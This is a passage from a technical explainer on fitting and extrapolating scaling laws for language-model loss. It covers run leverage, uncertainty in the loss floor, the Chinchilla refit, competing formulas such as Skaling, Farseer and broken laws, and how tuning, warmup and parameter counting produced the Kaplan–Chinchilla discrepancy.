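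Poor tuning can only raise the loss, so it biases the forecast in a predictable direction. If the smallest of the four runs is 2% too high for this reason, its weight of −0.5 makes the next forecast 1% too low. Careless tuning of the smallest models therefore produces optimistic forecasts, and the target run will look worse than expected even if nothing went wrong with it. A developer who can train the target only once may also miss its best settings. By the same formula, a single random configuration falls short by a third of the range even when γ is 1.

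Taking logarithms of the excess loss has the opposite effect, making the runs with the most compute the noisiest points on the line. If every run's loss is uncertain by 0.02 and the floor is 1.7, the error is 1.5% of the excess loss for a run at 3.0 but 6.7% for a run at 2.0. The run with the most compute also has the largest weight. Li and colleagues advise against fitting a power law by converting to logarithms, because this exaggerates errors at small values.

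Curvature is more serious than noise because its effect grows faster with distance. Suppose the true log-log curve bends upwards at a steady rate, and a straight line fitted to the four runs leaves residuals of only 0.2%, with the end runs above the line and the inner runs below it. The line will miss the next run by 1% and the one after that by 2.2%. But a steady bend is also symmetric, so the line would miss a run one step below the data by the same 1%.

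Curvature makes the largest run harder to predict only if the curve bends more sharply at high compute than at low compute, which can happen but is not a general rule. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that a single power law missed curvature at both small and large compute. If the fit's only mistake is leaving out a loss floor of 1.7, the log-log curve bends most sharply at a loss of 3.4 and less sharply below that, so for most modern language models the fit would be worse at low compute.

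A change of training recipe can make the largest run harder to predict than the smallest, because developers usually make such changes for the largest run and the smaller runs cannot show their effect. Without such a change, there is no general reason to expect the largest run to be harder to predict.

### What a Huber loss does to the top run

In the Huber loss of the standard Chinchilla procedure, as Mlodozeniec and Frei set it out, a run whose predicted log-loss is off by z has a penalty of

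½z² if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001

Once the prediction for a run is off by more than 0.1%, a larger error no longer increases the run's pull on the curve. This limits the effect of large errors, but a run far from the centre of the data still tilts the curve more than a run near the centre with the same pull.

In the four-run example, suppose the three smaller runs lie exactly on a line and the largest lies 2% above it. Least squares raises the next forecast by 2%. Under the Huber loss, a range of lines has the same lowest total penalty. One passes 1.5% below the largest run and raises the forecast by 0.7%, while another passes within 0.1% of that run and raises the forecast by 2.8%. Which line is chosen depends on where the search starts. Real runs would rarely produce an exact tie, but a very small difference in penalty would then decide between very different forecasts.

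With one more run, four lie on the line and only the fifth and largest is 2% above it. The Huber loss then gives very little weight to the top run, so the next forecast rises by only 0.2%, compared with 1.6% under least squares. If the top run was faulty and the old line still holds, the Huber forecast is much better. If the slope really changed after the fourth run, the next run will lie 4% above the old line, and the Huber forecast will be 3.8% too low, compared with 2.4% for least squares.

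Discounting an unusual run is sensible when it is one of hundreds at similar scales, but much less sensible when it is the only run at the highest compute. If the developer can afford it, repeating the run with another random seed would help show whether the unusual result is due to chance or a bend in the scaling curve. Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws using four penalties, including squared error and the Huber loss on log-losses. The choice of penalty changed the fitted laws somewhat less than other fitting decisions did, but the recommended amounts of training data still varied widely.

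Developers can also change the influence of the top run by weighting the runs. If the largest of the four runs has half the random error of the others, least squares should count it four times. Its weight in the next forecast then rises from 1 to 1.29. Counting it more heavily reduces the expected error if the run is more reliable, but otherwise makes the forecast depend more on a single result. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), a study of language models that read bytes instead of tokens, compared equal weights with two alternatives, one that let the large-compute runs dominate and one that minimized relative error. It kept equal weights because the fits for byte-based models were more sensitive under the alternatives.

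### Refitting without the largest runs

Leaving out each run in turn shows which runs a forecast depends on. In the four-run example, leaving out the largest raises the standard deviation of the forecast for 10²² FLOP from 1.22σ to 2.20σ. Leaving out the 10¹⁹ run changes nothing, because its weight is zero. A run's value depends on the target, so *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses runs for their effect on the extrapolation.

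Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula in this way on three sets of runs: the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, a published set with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion. They fitted the formula to all the models in each set, then only to those up to about 100 million parameters, then to those up to 400 million. For their own models, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted substantially with the 100-million cutoff.

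In their own set, this cutoff removes only 8 of 74 combinations of model size and training length. One of the eight is the only 1-billion-parameter model, which by the usual formula used about eight times as much compute as any other. A few high-compute runs evidently had a large effect on the conclusion. The result is weaker evidence about errors in predicted loss, because loss changes slowly near the best ratio, so two laws can recommend very different ratios while predicting similar losses.

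In a law with both parameters and tokens, compute alone does not determine a run's leverage. The general formula for the uncertainty of the fitted constants is approximately

σ²·(JᵀJ)⁻¹

where J is a table with a row for each run and a column for each constant. Each entry is the change in that run's predicted loss when the constant changes slightly. If two columns are nearly proportional, the runs cannot separate the two constants, and small errors in the losses become large errors in both.

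This happens when parameters and tokens grow in step, because their effects on the loss then can't be separated. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained on Wikipedia. The fitted amplitude A for model size was about 4.3 million when parameters and tokens grew in step, and 239 when they varied separately. The constants clearly depended on the choice of runs, although the two laws' predictions may differ much less than the amplitudes, because a larger exponent can offset a larger amplitude.

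Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, or only those with at least 22. Above 10²² FLOP, the first group gave a best ratio below 18 and the second gave one above 22, so each estimate stayed within the range of ratios the researchers had chosen.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2024) shows the direction of the error more clearly. It fits the same formula to increasingly large subsets of its runs, adding models trained on far more tokens than usual for their size. Fits limited to typical ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of extra data. A developer who used such a fit to plan a small model with very long training would expect a lower loss than the model would reach.

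*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) warns that changing the range of compute used in the fit can also dramatically change the predictions of laws with compute as the only input. Its rule of thumb is to start the range where the loss curves of the two smallest models cross and end it where those of the two largest cross. This excludes the parts of the range where there is no neighbouring model size to compare with, but it also discards some of the data that took the most compute to produce.

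Some conclusions hold when runs are removed. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants reported for the Chinchilla law do not fit the Chinchilla data. Their own constants fitted much better whether or not they excluded the five runs with the highest losses. But this test gives little evidence about whether the result depends on the runs with the lowest losses.

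The choice of formula can matter more than the leverage of any run. In the test on 112 high-compute Farseer runs, the *Skaling* formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. It combines Chinchilla's separate exponents with an interaction between parameters and data. Both formulas were fitted to the same low-compute runs, with the same random errors, and tested on the same high-compute ones. Noise in the largest fitted runs therefore cannot explain most of the Chinchilla formula's error, and repeating those runs would have helped less than changing the formula.

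## Why small runs leave the loss floor and the curve's shape uncertain

A developer has to infer the loss floor from runs whose losses are far above it, by judging how fast the improvements are shrinking. Small runs give a poor estimate of that rate, and they can't show whether the curve keeps its shape at higher compute.

### How a wrong floor can fit the data

Let C = 1 stand for the compute of the smallest run, and compare two scaling curves with different floors:

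L = 1.7 + 1.5·C^(−0.15)

L = 1.4 + 1.8·C^(−0.1117)

| Compute | Loss with floor 1.7 | Loss with floor 1.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.200 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 2.762 | 2.792 | +1.1% |
| 100 | 2.452 | 2.476 | +1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.232 | 2.232 | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.077 | 2.043 | −1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.967 | 1.897 | −3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.889 | 1.785 | −5.5% |

A developer with runs at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would have to tell the curves apart by a difference of about 1% in the two middle runs. Giving the 1.4 curve an amplitude of 1.784 and an exponent of 0.1124 instead makes them even harder to tell apart. It then stays within 0.6% of the 1.7 curve at all four runs, and the gap at 1,000,000 widens to 5.9%.

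The gap is large when measured in compute. Suppose the developer fits the 1.7 curve but the 1.4 curve in the table is true. The run at 1,000,000 then reaches the loss that the fitted curve predicts for about 210 times as much compute. If the developer fits the 1.4 curve and the 1.7 curve is true, the run only reaches the loss predicted for about 8.5 times less compute. The factors differ so much because the 1.7 curve is nearly flat at that scale. The factors are only 1.9 and 1.6 at 10,000, one tenfold step beyond the data.

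The trade-off comes from the way a power law flattens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by r = 10^(−a), so each improvement is also r times the one before. On the 1.7 curve the loss falls by 0.438, 0.310 and 0.220, and r is 0.708. On the 1.4 curve it falls by 0.408, 0.316 and 0.244, and r is 0.773. If the pattern continues for ever, the remaining improvements form a geometric series, and adding them up gives the floor:

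E = L_top − d·r/(1 − r)

Here L_top is the loss of the largest run and d is the last improvement in loss. For the 1.7 curve, the formula gives 2.232 − 0.220 × 0.708/0.292, or about 1.70.

So the floor depends on r, which the developer estimates from differences between differences in loss, and small errors in the losses can change the result a lot. Suppose the true losses at 10, 100 and 1,000 lie on the curve with a floor of 1.7, but the middle run comes out 0.01 too high, an error of 0.4%. The three losses then imply a floor of 1.48 and an exponent of 0.116. If the middle run comes out 0.01 too low instead, the implied floor is 1.83 and the exponent is 0.184.

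The amplitude also has to change. In these units it is the smallest run's loss above the floor, so lowering the floor by 0.3 raises the amplitude by 0.3. If compute is instead measured in FLOP and the smallest run used 10¹⁸ FLOP, the two amplitudes are about 750 and 184, even though the curves nearly coincide over the data.

More runs and repeated seeds reduce the uncertainty, and a wider range of compute reduces it faster. But a developer can't remove it by training a model that gets close to the floor, because coming within 0.1 of the floor on the 1.7 curve would take about 70,000 times the compute of the largest of the four runs.

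### Fits that agree on the data and diverge beyond it

The diverging fits of Lourie and colleagues show this problem in real training runs. Each fit used a separate sample of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agree near the data but separate beyond it because their estimated loss floors vary widely. All the samples came from the same experiment, so the disagreement comes from sampling error rather than a change in architecture or data.

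Lourie and colleagues conclude that comparing two designs by extrapolating far enough amounts to comparing two estimates of the loss floor, and that these estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off. They compared two transformer designs that normalize, or rescale, the numbers passing through the network either before or after each main block of computation, and the result depended on how they fitted the floor. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, normalizing afterwards eventually looked better, at sizes beyond any they tested, but normalizing beforehand stayed ahead when the designs shared a floor.

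The two versions predicted the held-out 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the test could not show which was right. Lourie and colleagues favour normalizing beforehand, partly because it does better near the data, where the laws are most reliable. It is sensible to assume that both designs share a floor when they train on the same text, since the floor is meant to reflect how unpredictable that text is. But the assumption would fail if one design had some lasting limitation.

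Mlodozeniec and Frei, whose refits of published runs differed so widely on compute, also developed an algorithm to find all the constants that fit almost equally well. They express the amplitude as the excess loss at the scale of the smallest run, as in the example above, and replace the exponent a with e^(−a), so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss at the fitted runs. The algorithm takes a range for each constant. Setting every constant to its lowest value gives a lower limit on the predictions within those ranges, and setting every constant to its highest gives an upper limit. If even the most favourable predictions within these limits fit worse than a law the algorithm has already found, it discards the ranges. Otherwise it splits them and checks each part the same way.

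For a law with one input, the surviving constants form a long, curved region, in which the floor, amplitude and exponent can all change a good deal as long as they change together. (Mlodozeniec and Frei drew this region with a very loose tolerance, about 90 times the lowest penalty, to make its shape visible. Their simulated fits within 1% of the lowest penalty also diverged.)

The same method gives upper and lower limits for the forecast at a chosen scale, which show uncertainty that a single curve hides. The limits span the predictions of the fits within a chosen tolerance, but they are not a confidence interval, because the method doesn't estimate how probable each fit is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) takes a probabilistic approach instead, and notes that most existing methods return only a single estimate.

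### The two floors of the Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law for language models has two quite different published estimates of its loss floor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.6934 in 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce that fit and got 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. Without the original data, they recovered 245 runs from a published figure and read each loss from the colour of its point, to an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five runs that had unusually high losses and very little data for their size. Including those five raises the estimate to 1.89, so the standard error doesn't capture the uncertainty from even this one choice about the data.

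The laws were:

Hoffmann and colleagues: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Besiroglu and colleagues: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The data amplitudes differ by a factor of five, yet for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the original law predicts a loss of 2.635 and the replication predicts 2.633. The replication's floor is 0.124 higher and its data term is 0.123 lower, so the changes cancel almost exactly. They no longer cancel in larger runs, because the data term shrinks while the floor stays constant. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original law predicts 1.92 and the replication predicts 1.97. At 20 tokens per parameter, that gap corresponds to a factor of about four in compute under the original law.

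At 10²⁶ FLOP and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the original law predicts a loss of 1.80 and the replication predicts 1.88. The original forecast is below the replication's loss floor, so if the replication is right, no amount of training would reach it.

The original fit was the worse of the two because its optimizer stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues report that one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed this happened because the team averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. The average and the sum are minimized by the same parameters, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, so its changes fell below the optimizer's stopping threshold sooner. Hoffmann's paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

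With the rounding corrected, the two laws' errors no longer look strikingly different on a plot, although the replication still fits clearly better in a statistical test. This shows how little one can learn about the floor from a plot of the fit.

The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law many times to random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the constants vary. Each refit stopped almost where it had started, so the constants hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues ran the refits to completion and got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They calculate that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues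 probably had fewer than 500.

The misfit also affected the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Taken literally, the original law implies about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, whereas the replication implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. Even the corrected fit is consistent with anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some errors do less damage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the models' parameter counts in four ways. The main Chinchilla results held up under sizable distortions, though additive or systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute. A developer can therefore have a usable rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data without knowing the loss floor.

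### What each formula implies at the top of the range

The replication kept the Chinchilla formula and changed only its constants. A different formula can change the estimated loss floor much more, because each formula extends the curve differently.

A straight power law with no floor implies that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the total loss by the same percentage. Such a line through the two largest runs on the 1.7 curve predicts a loss of 1.68 at 1,000,000, which is 11% too low and below the true floor. Adding a floor fixes this, but the curve still has a single exponent at every scale. Zhao and Ren describe a single exponent as accurate only for a middle stretch, between an early plateau where the model has learned little and a late one near the floor.

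Because the Chinchilla formula puts model size and data in separate terms, it implies that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. *Skaling*, a study by researchers at Meta, tested this on hundreds of training runs by estimating how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. Under the Chinchilla formula the change would be zero, but the estimates were non-zero across the grid of runs and mostly negative, meaning that extra parameters generally reduce the loss more when there is more data.

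The Skaling formula allows for this with one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. An older OpenAI formula also coupled parameters and data but, unlike Skaling, tied their exponents together. In the Meta study's main fits, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. A k below 1 makes the bracketed part shrink more slowly at large scale, so the formula can fit the flattening curve with a lower floor.

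Farseer is the name of both a formula and the public set of runs its developers released. The formula has nine constants and lets the amplitude and exponent for data depend on model size, so a forecast for a larger model must extrapolate the change in the exponent as well as the loss.

The estimated floor depends heavily on the choice of formula. On the Meta researchers' runs, it was 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with Skaling. On the Farseer runs, it was 0.45 with Chinchilla and 0.03 with Skaling. The researchers do not take this to mean that the loss could fall to almost nothing, because none of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore determined the total loss but not how much of it was floor.

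Refitting one formula to different subsets of the runs would not have shown how much the estimated floor depends on the choice of formula. On the Meta runs, the estimate varied between subsets with a standard deviation of only 0.02 for Chinchilla and 0.06 for Skaling. The two formulas' estimates differed by 0.61, at least ten times either standard deviation. An error bar calculated with one formula covers only the uncertainty that remains if that formula is correct.

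A broken neural scaling law joins several power laws into one smooth curve. With one break, and in the notation used here, it is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

The exponent is a when compute is well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and a + c when compute is well above d. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp break. Each further break adds another factor and three more constants. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, note that enough segments could fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is not a reason to favor the formula. The formula continues as an ordinary power law beyond the last break in the data.

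### How much the richer formulas help

The Meta researchers sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by ratio of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, for a total of 112 test runs. For comparison, they also fitted a separate law to each group with compute as its only input.

| Formula | Error on all 112 runs | Error near the optimal ratio |
|---|---|---|
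| Skaling | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Farseer | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| Compute only, one fit per group | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 3.47% |

The researchers who ran the test also proposed the winning formula, Skaling, so an independent replication would be useful. Skaling's overall error was 3.9 times lower than Chinchilla's, but the researchers also report cases where it had little or no advantage. On seven larger Farseer runs, well beyond the rest in both model size and data, the error was 2.31% for Skaling and 2.46% for Chinchilla. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the two formulas were about equally accurate, and k was much closer to 1.

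The evidence for Skaling is stronger on the Meta team's own runs. The team tested it on three models trained with about 10²² FLOP, roughly ten times the compute of any other run in the set. Skaling's error was 0.70%, compared with 5.17% for Chinchilla. When the researchers fitted only small models and short training runs, the errors rose to 1.15% for Skaling and 14.63% for Chinchilla. Three models is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck.

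In this comparison, the compute-only law was the most accurate of the four near the optimal ratio of parameters to data, where most developers would train a large model if they cared only about its loss. The law has three constants and ignores the interaction between parameters and data, which matters less when their ratio is fixed. The Chinchilla formula's poor performance is therefore not a reason to distrust all simple laws. Developers can't use the compute-only law to decide how to divide a budget, but that doesn't matter if they have already chosen the ratio.

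A formula with more constants doesn't reliably predict better. Bryant and Liu tested the Farseer and Chinchilla formulas on the runs with the most compute. On the Farseer runs, Farseer had an error of 0.7%, compared with 2.2% for Chinchilla. The two tied at 3.7% on models trained for an unusually long time for their size, and Farseer was slightly worse on models trained repeatedly on the same text, at 9.8% to Chinchilla's 9.3%. When the Meta researchers extrapolated to more data on Farseer's own dataset, Farseer's error was 4.1% and Chinchilla's was 2.0%. They had tried several optimizers and suspected that the Farseer formula is harder to fit. A developer with a few dozen runs would face the same difficulty.

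The broken law had even larger errors in Bryant and Liu's comparison, 6.7% on the Chinchilla runs and 10.4% on the Farseer runs. Bryant and Liu followed the usual practice of fitting it as a curve in one variable, so it probably did badly because it could not separate the effects of model size and data. Their comparison is therefore not a fair test of whether loss curves have breaks.

Caballero and colleagues got much better results with curves that have only one input. They compared five formulas on a public benchmark of results at increasing amounts of training data, and the broken law gave the best extrapolation for 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The results on most of these tasks are error rates, not language-model loss. The broken law also extrapolated loss best for three of five language models, but an ordinary power law with a floor was never off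 by more than about 0.2%, which left little room for improvement.

### Bends beyond the data

The strongest case for a broken law is a curve that visibly bends. Caballero and colleagues studied one by training transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. The broken law extrapolated the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend.

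Caballero and colleagues then removed the noise by replacing the real results with points calculated from the fitted curve, which is equivalent to averaging an unlimited number of repeat runs. The fit still needed points up to about 415 examples, close to the bend. Averaging more runs helps locate a bend that has begun, but it can't reveal one that is still far away. They say that no method currently exists to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the fitted range.

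Suppose the exponent in the formula will increase by 0.05 at some compute d, and the developer's largest run uses a tenth of d. A sharp break (f = 0.1) lowers that run's excess loss by less than one part in a trillion, while a gradual break (f = 1) lowers it by 0.5%. The developer could in principle detect a 0.5% change, but a slightly different floor and exponent would explain it just as well as a break. At 100 times d, either break lowers the excess loss by about 21%.

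A simple law can't follow a bend, so fitting one to bent data gives a bad forecast. A richer formula can follow the bend, but the constants that describe a break can be estimated reliably only with runs on both sides of it. Without those runs, the extra constants fit noise, and the forecast may be worse than that of a simple law. Caballero and colleagues found that runs far below a sharp break often do nothing to improve the extrapolation, so a developer who sees a bend should use the remaining budget for runs above it.

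A simple law's forecast therefore depends on the curve having no sharp break between the largest fitted run and the target, which the small runs alone cannot establish. For language-model loss, the best evidence that the curve stays smooth is that some long forecasts have held, such as GPT-4's at 10,000 times the fitted compute and Delphi's at about 300 times. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from developers who tightly controlled their training recipes.

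## When the largest run is not trained like the smaller ones

Every extrapolation assumes that the target run belongs to the same series as the runs in the fit. For Bryant and Liu, this requires choosing hyperparameters by the same procedure for every run. Using identical settings isn't enough, because they may suit a large model and handicap a small one.

What matters is how close each run comes to the best loss its compute allows. Let m(C) be a run's excess loss divided by the lowest excess loss that anyone could reach with the same compute, architecture and data. The observed curve is then

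L(C) − E = m(C)·A·C^(−a)

where m is never below 1. If m is the same for every run, it only raises the amplitude and the forecast still holds. If the small runs are badly tuned and the larger ones are not, m falls as compute grows and the fitted curve is too steep. If m is constant in the small runs but rises in the target run, the curve is right for the small runs and the target misses it. The forecast is too optimistic in both cases. It is too pessimistic if the developer takes more care over the target than over the small runs.

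Suppose m falls steadily from 1.2 to 1.0 over a thousandfold range of compute, and the true exponent is 0.15. With a known floor, the fit gives an exponent of 0.176. At a thousand times the largest fitted compute, the forecast excess loss is 17% too low, because the forecast extends the decline in m even though m can't fall below 1. Even with perfect tuning, the target run only reaches the loss that the fitted curve predicts for about 2.8 times less compute.

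### The disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at 0.50 in the Chinchilla study. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model under Kaplan's law is 155 times larger and is trained on 6.5 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and tokens each grow about 32 times.

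Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The law gives a size of about 500 billion parameters for that much compute, so OpenAI didn't follow it exactly.

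By the Chinchilla law with the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, GPT-3 used about 1.6 times the compute that a model with 20 tokens per parameter would have needed to reach the same loss. This factor would have grown with scale. At the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla, Kaplan's law gives an optimum of about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, and the factor is between six and seven by the same calculation. Both factors are only indicative, because GPT-3 used different data and the 820-billion-parameter model would have had far fewer tokens per parameter than usual. DeepMind instead trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

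Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for all its runs, including the short ones. To test this explanation, Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the Kaplan team's choices one after another. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

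| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run's length | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token. Kaplan's team left it out when counting parameters and compute. This omits about 10% of the compute in the reproduction's larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

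The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. For many small models, this was longer than the optimal length of the entire training run, so they had to train on extra text to finish the warmup. This made small models appear to need more data than they do, and large models appear to need less by comparison. Setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters removed the problem.

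Hoffmann's explanation turned out to matter little. Kaplan's schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but none of the best runs in the reproduction needed more than 10 billion, so their learning rate had hardly begun to fall. Even so, matching the decay to each run's length changed the exponent by only 0.03. The runs in the last row used no decay, and their result agrees almost exactly with the Chinchilla law.

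That row came from tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging constants separately for each model size. With Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small runs took only a few hundred training steps. Kaplan's team noticed this and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered the exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of the blame on parameter counting. They fitted a simple relation to the sizes of the Chinchilla models:

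total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

Here N excludes the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up half of all parameters when N is about 10 million but only 1% when N is 10 billion. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, and counted parameters as Kaplan had. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. For real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

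The two explanations overlap but differ in how much they attribute to each cause. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the counting step accounts for 0.13 of the total change of 0.34, whereas Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to counting. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly Kaplan's scale, while Pearce and Song trained with about a thousandth of the compute, where embeddings dominate, and did not examine the warmup. These differences favour the smaller share. The exact share of each cause also depends on the order in which the corrections are applied.

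Kaplan's team used the same settings at every size, and the small runs, rather than the largest, were not comparable with the rest. This problem did not show in the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb, the power law for model size had an R² (the share of variation the fit explains) of 0.999 in the reproduction of Kaplan and 0.997 after all the corrections.

The same choices affected the loss curve in opposite directions. Undercounting the compute of small runs makes the curve too flat. In the earlier four-run example, undercounting the smallest run's compute tenfold would make the next forecast of excess loss 17% too high. Long warmups and oversized batches raise the loss of small runs and make the curve too steep. In the reproduction, these errors nearly cancelled, perhaps by coincidence, so the loss curves before and after the corrections almost overlapped. A developer could therefore have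 forecast the loss fairly well while choosing a badly proportioned model.

### How much tuning small runs need

Porian and colleagues found that the shorter warmup and the tuned optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute but did little at high compute. In the four-run example, raising the smallest run's loss from 3.2 to 3.7 makes the next forecast of excess loss 13% too low. Only the tuned series followed a power law with a floor closely enough to extrapolate. A 901-million-parameter model trained with about three times the compute of the largest run in the fit matched the predicted trend, though that is a short extrapolation.

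Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning they needed to extrapolate accurately from models of at most 34 million parameters to models of 268 million, which take 64 times the compute. At each size, they drew random configurations of seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best results. With 4 or 16 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and the fit became accurate only with 256.

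If compute grows with the square of model size, searching 256 configurations at each of the four fitted sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run. A developer planning a much larger model therefore has little reason to skip this search.

Small models need the long search because good configurations are rarer for them. At the shares given earlier, 7.9% for a 4-million-parameter model and 28.1% for one of 134 million, four random tries have a 28% chance of finding at least one good configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. (The standard for a good configuration is loose, since 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token for typical English text.)

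Because larger models seem easier to tune, equal tuning effort at every model size makes m fall as compute grows, and even an easily tuned target run may do worse than forecast. But the evidence for easier tuning stops at a few hundred million parameters, and Lourie and colleagues caution that the pattern might change if the settings were scaled differently.

### Small-scale rankings that reverse

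The best setting for a small model may work poorly for a large one, even if a larger share of settings works well for the large model. Luke Metz's *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling* gives an example. Metz trained simple networks with three hidden layers to classify images, and chose a learning rate of 0.0003 using networks 64, 128 and 256 units wide. At that rate, the losses of eight networks lay almost exactly on a straight line over more than two orders of magnitude in width. Metz then extended the line by a little over one more order of magnitude, and the wider network did far worse than predicted.

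To find the cause, Metz trained networks at 12 widths with 12 learning rates and three random starts each, for a total of 432 runs. The best learning rate fell as the networks grew, so the rate that worked best at small widths was too high at large ones. With a lower rate, the wide network would have come close to the original forecast, so the curve was a fair estimate of what a well-tuned network could do.

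Metz suggests using a scaling law to predict the best achievable result and treating a worse result as a sign of bad settings. This works only if the small runs were well tuned. Otherwise, engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault in a run that has none.

The example covers only one kind of network and one hyperparameter, but the best settings for language models also change somewhat with scale. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict the loss of individual configurations at 268 million parameters from smaller models. Their squared error was about a third lower when they let the best settings change with scale than when they kept them fixed, although the ranking of such methods depended on the fitting procedure. In the best case, a developer can fit a second scaling law to the settings themselves, as Metz did for the learning rate and Marin did for Delphi.

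### Schedules, batch size and instability

The learning-rate schedule affects the loss but hardly changes the best model size. Porian and colleagues found that the benefit of decay grew with compute. If a developer fits runs with a constant rate and then decays the rate in the target run, the forecast will be too pessimistic. The forecast will be too optimistic if the smaller runs completed their decay but the target run stops before completing its own.

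Mixing checkpoints with finished runs can also distort a forecast. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a run planned to end there, because its learning rate is still high. If these checkpoints supply most of the low-compute points, the curve is too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by training at a constant learning rate, saving eight checkpoints, and continuing briefly from each while lowering the rate. Using the results from these continued runs cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

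Using the same batch size for every run can make the forecast loss too low, whether the batch is chosen for the target or for the small models. A batch that suits the target leaves small models with too few steps, which raises their loss and steepens the fitted curve. In the tuning runs of Porian and colleagues, the best batch size grew with model size, so a batch chosen for small models will probably be too small for the target and raise its loss above the forecast.

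Batch size also interacts with other settings. In that study's first tuning runs, small batches did badly. They did better once the researchers raised the constant that controls how long the optimizer averages past gradients. If the researchers had varied only batch size and learning rate, they would have wrongly concluded that small batches perform badly.

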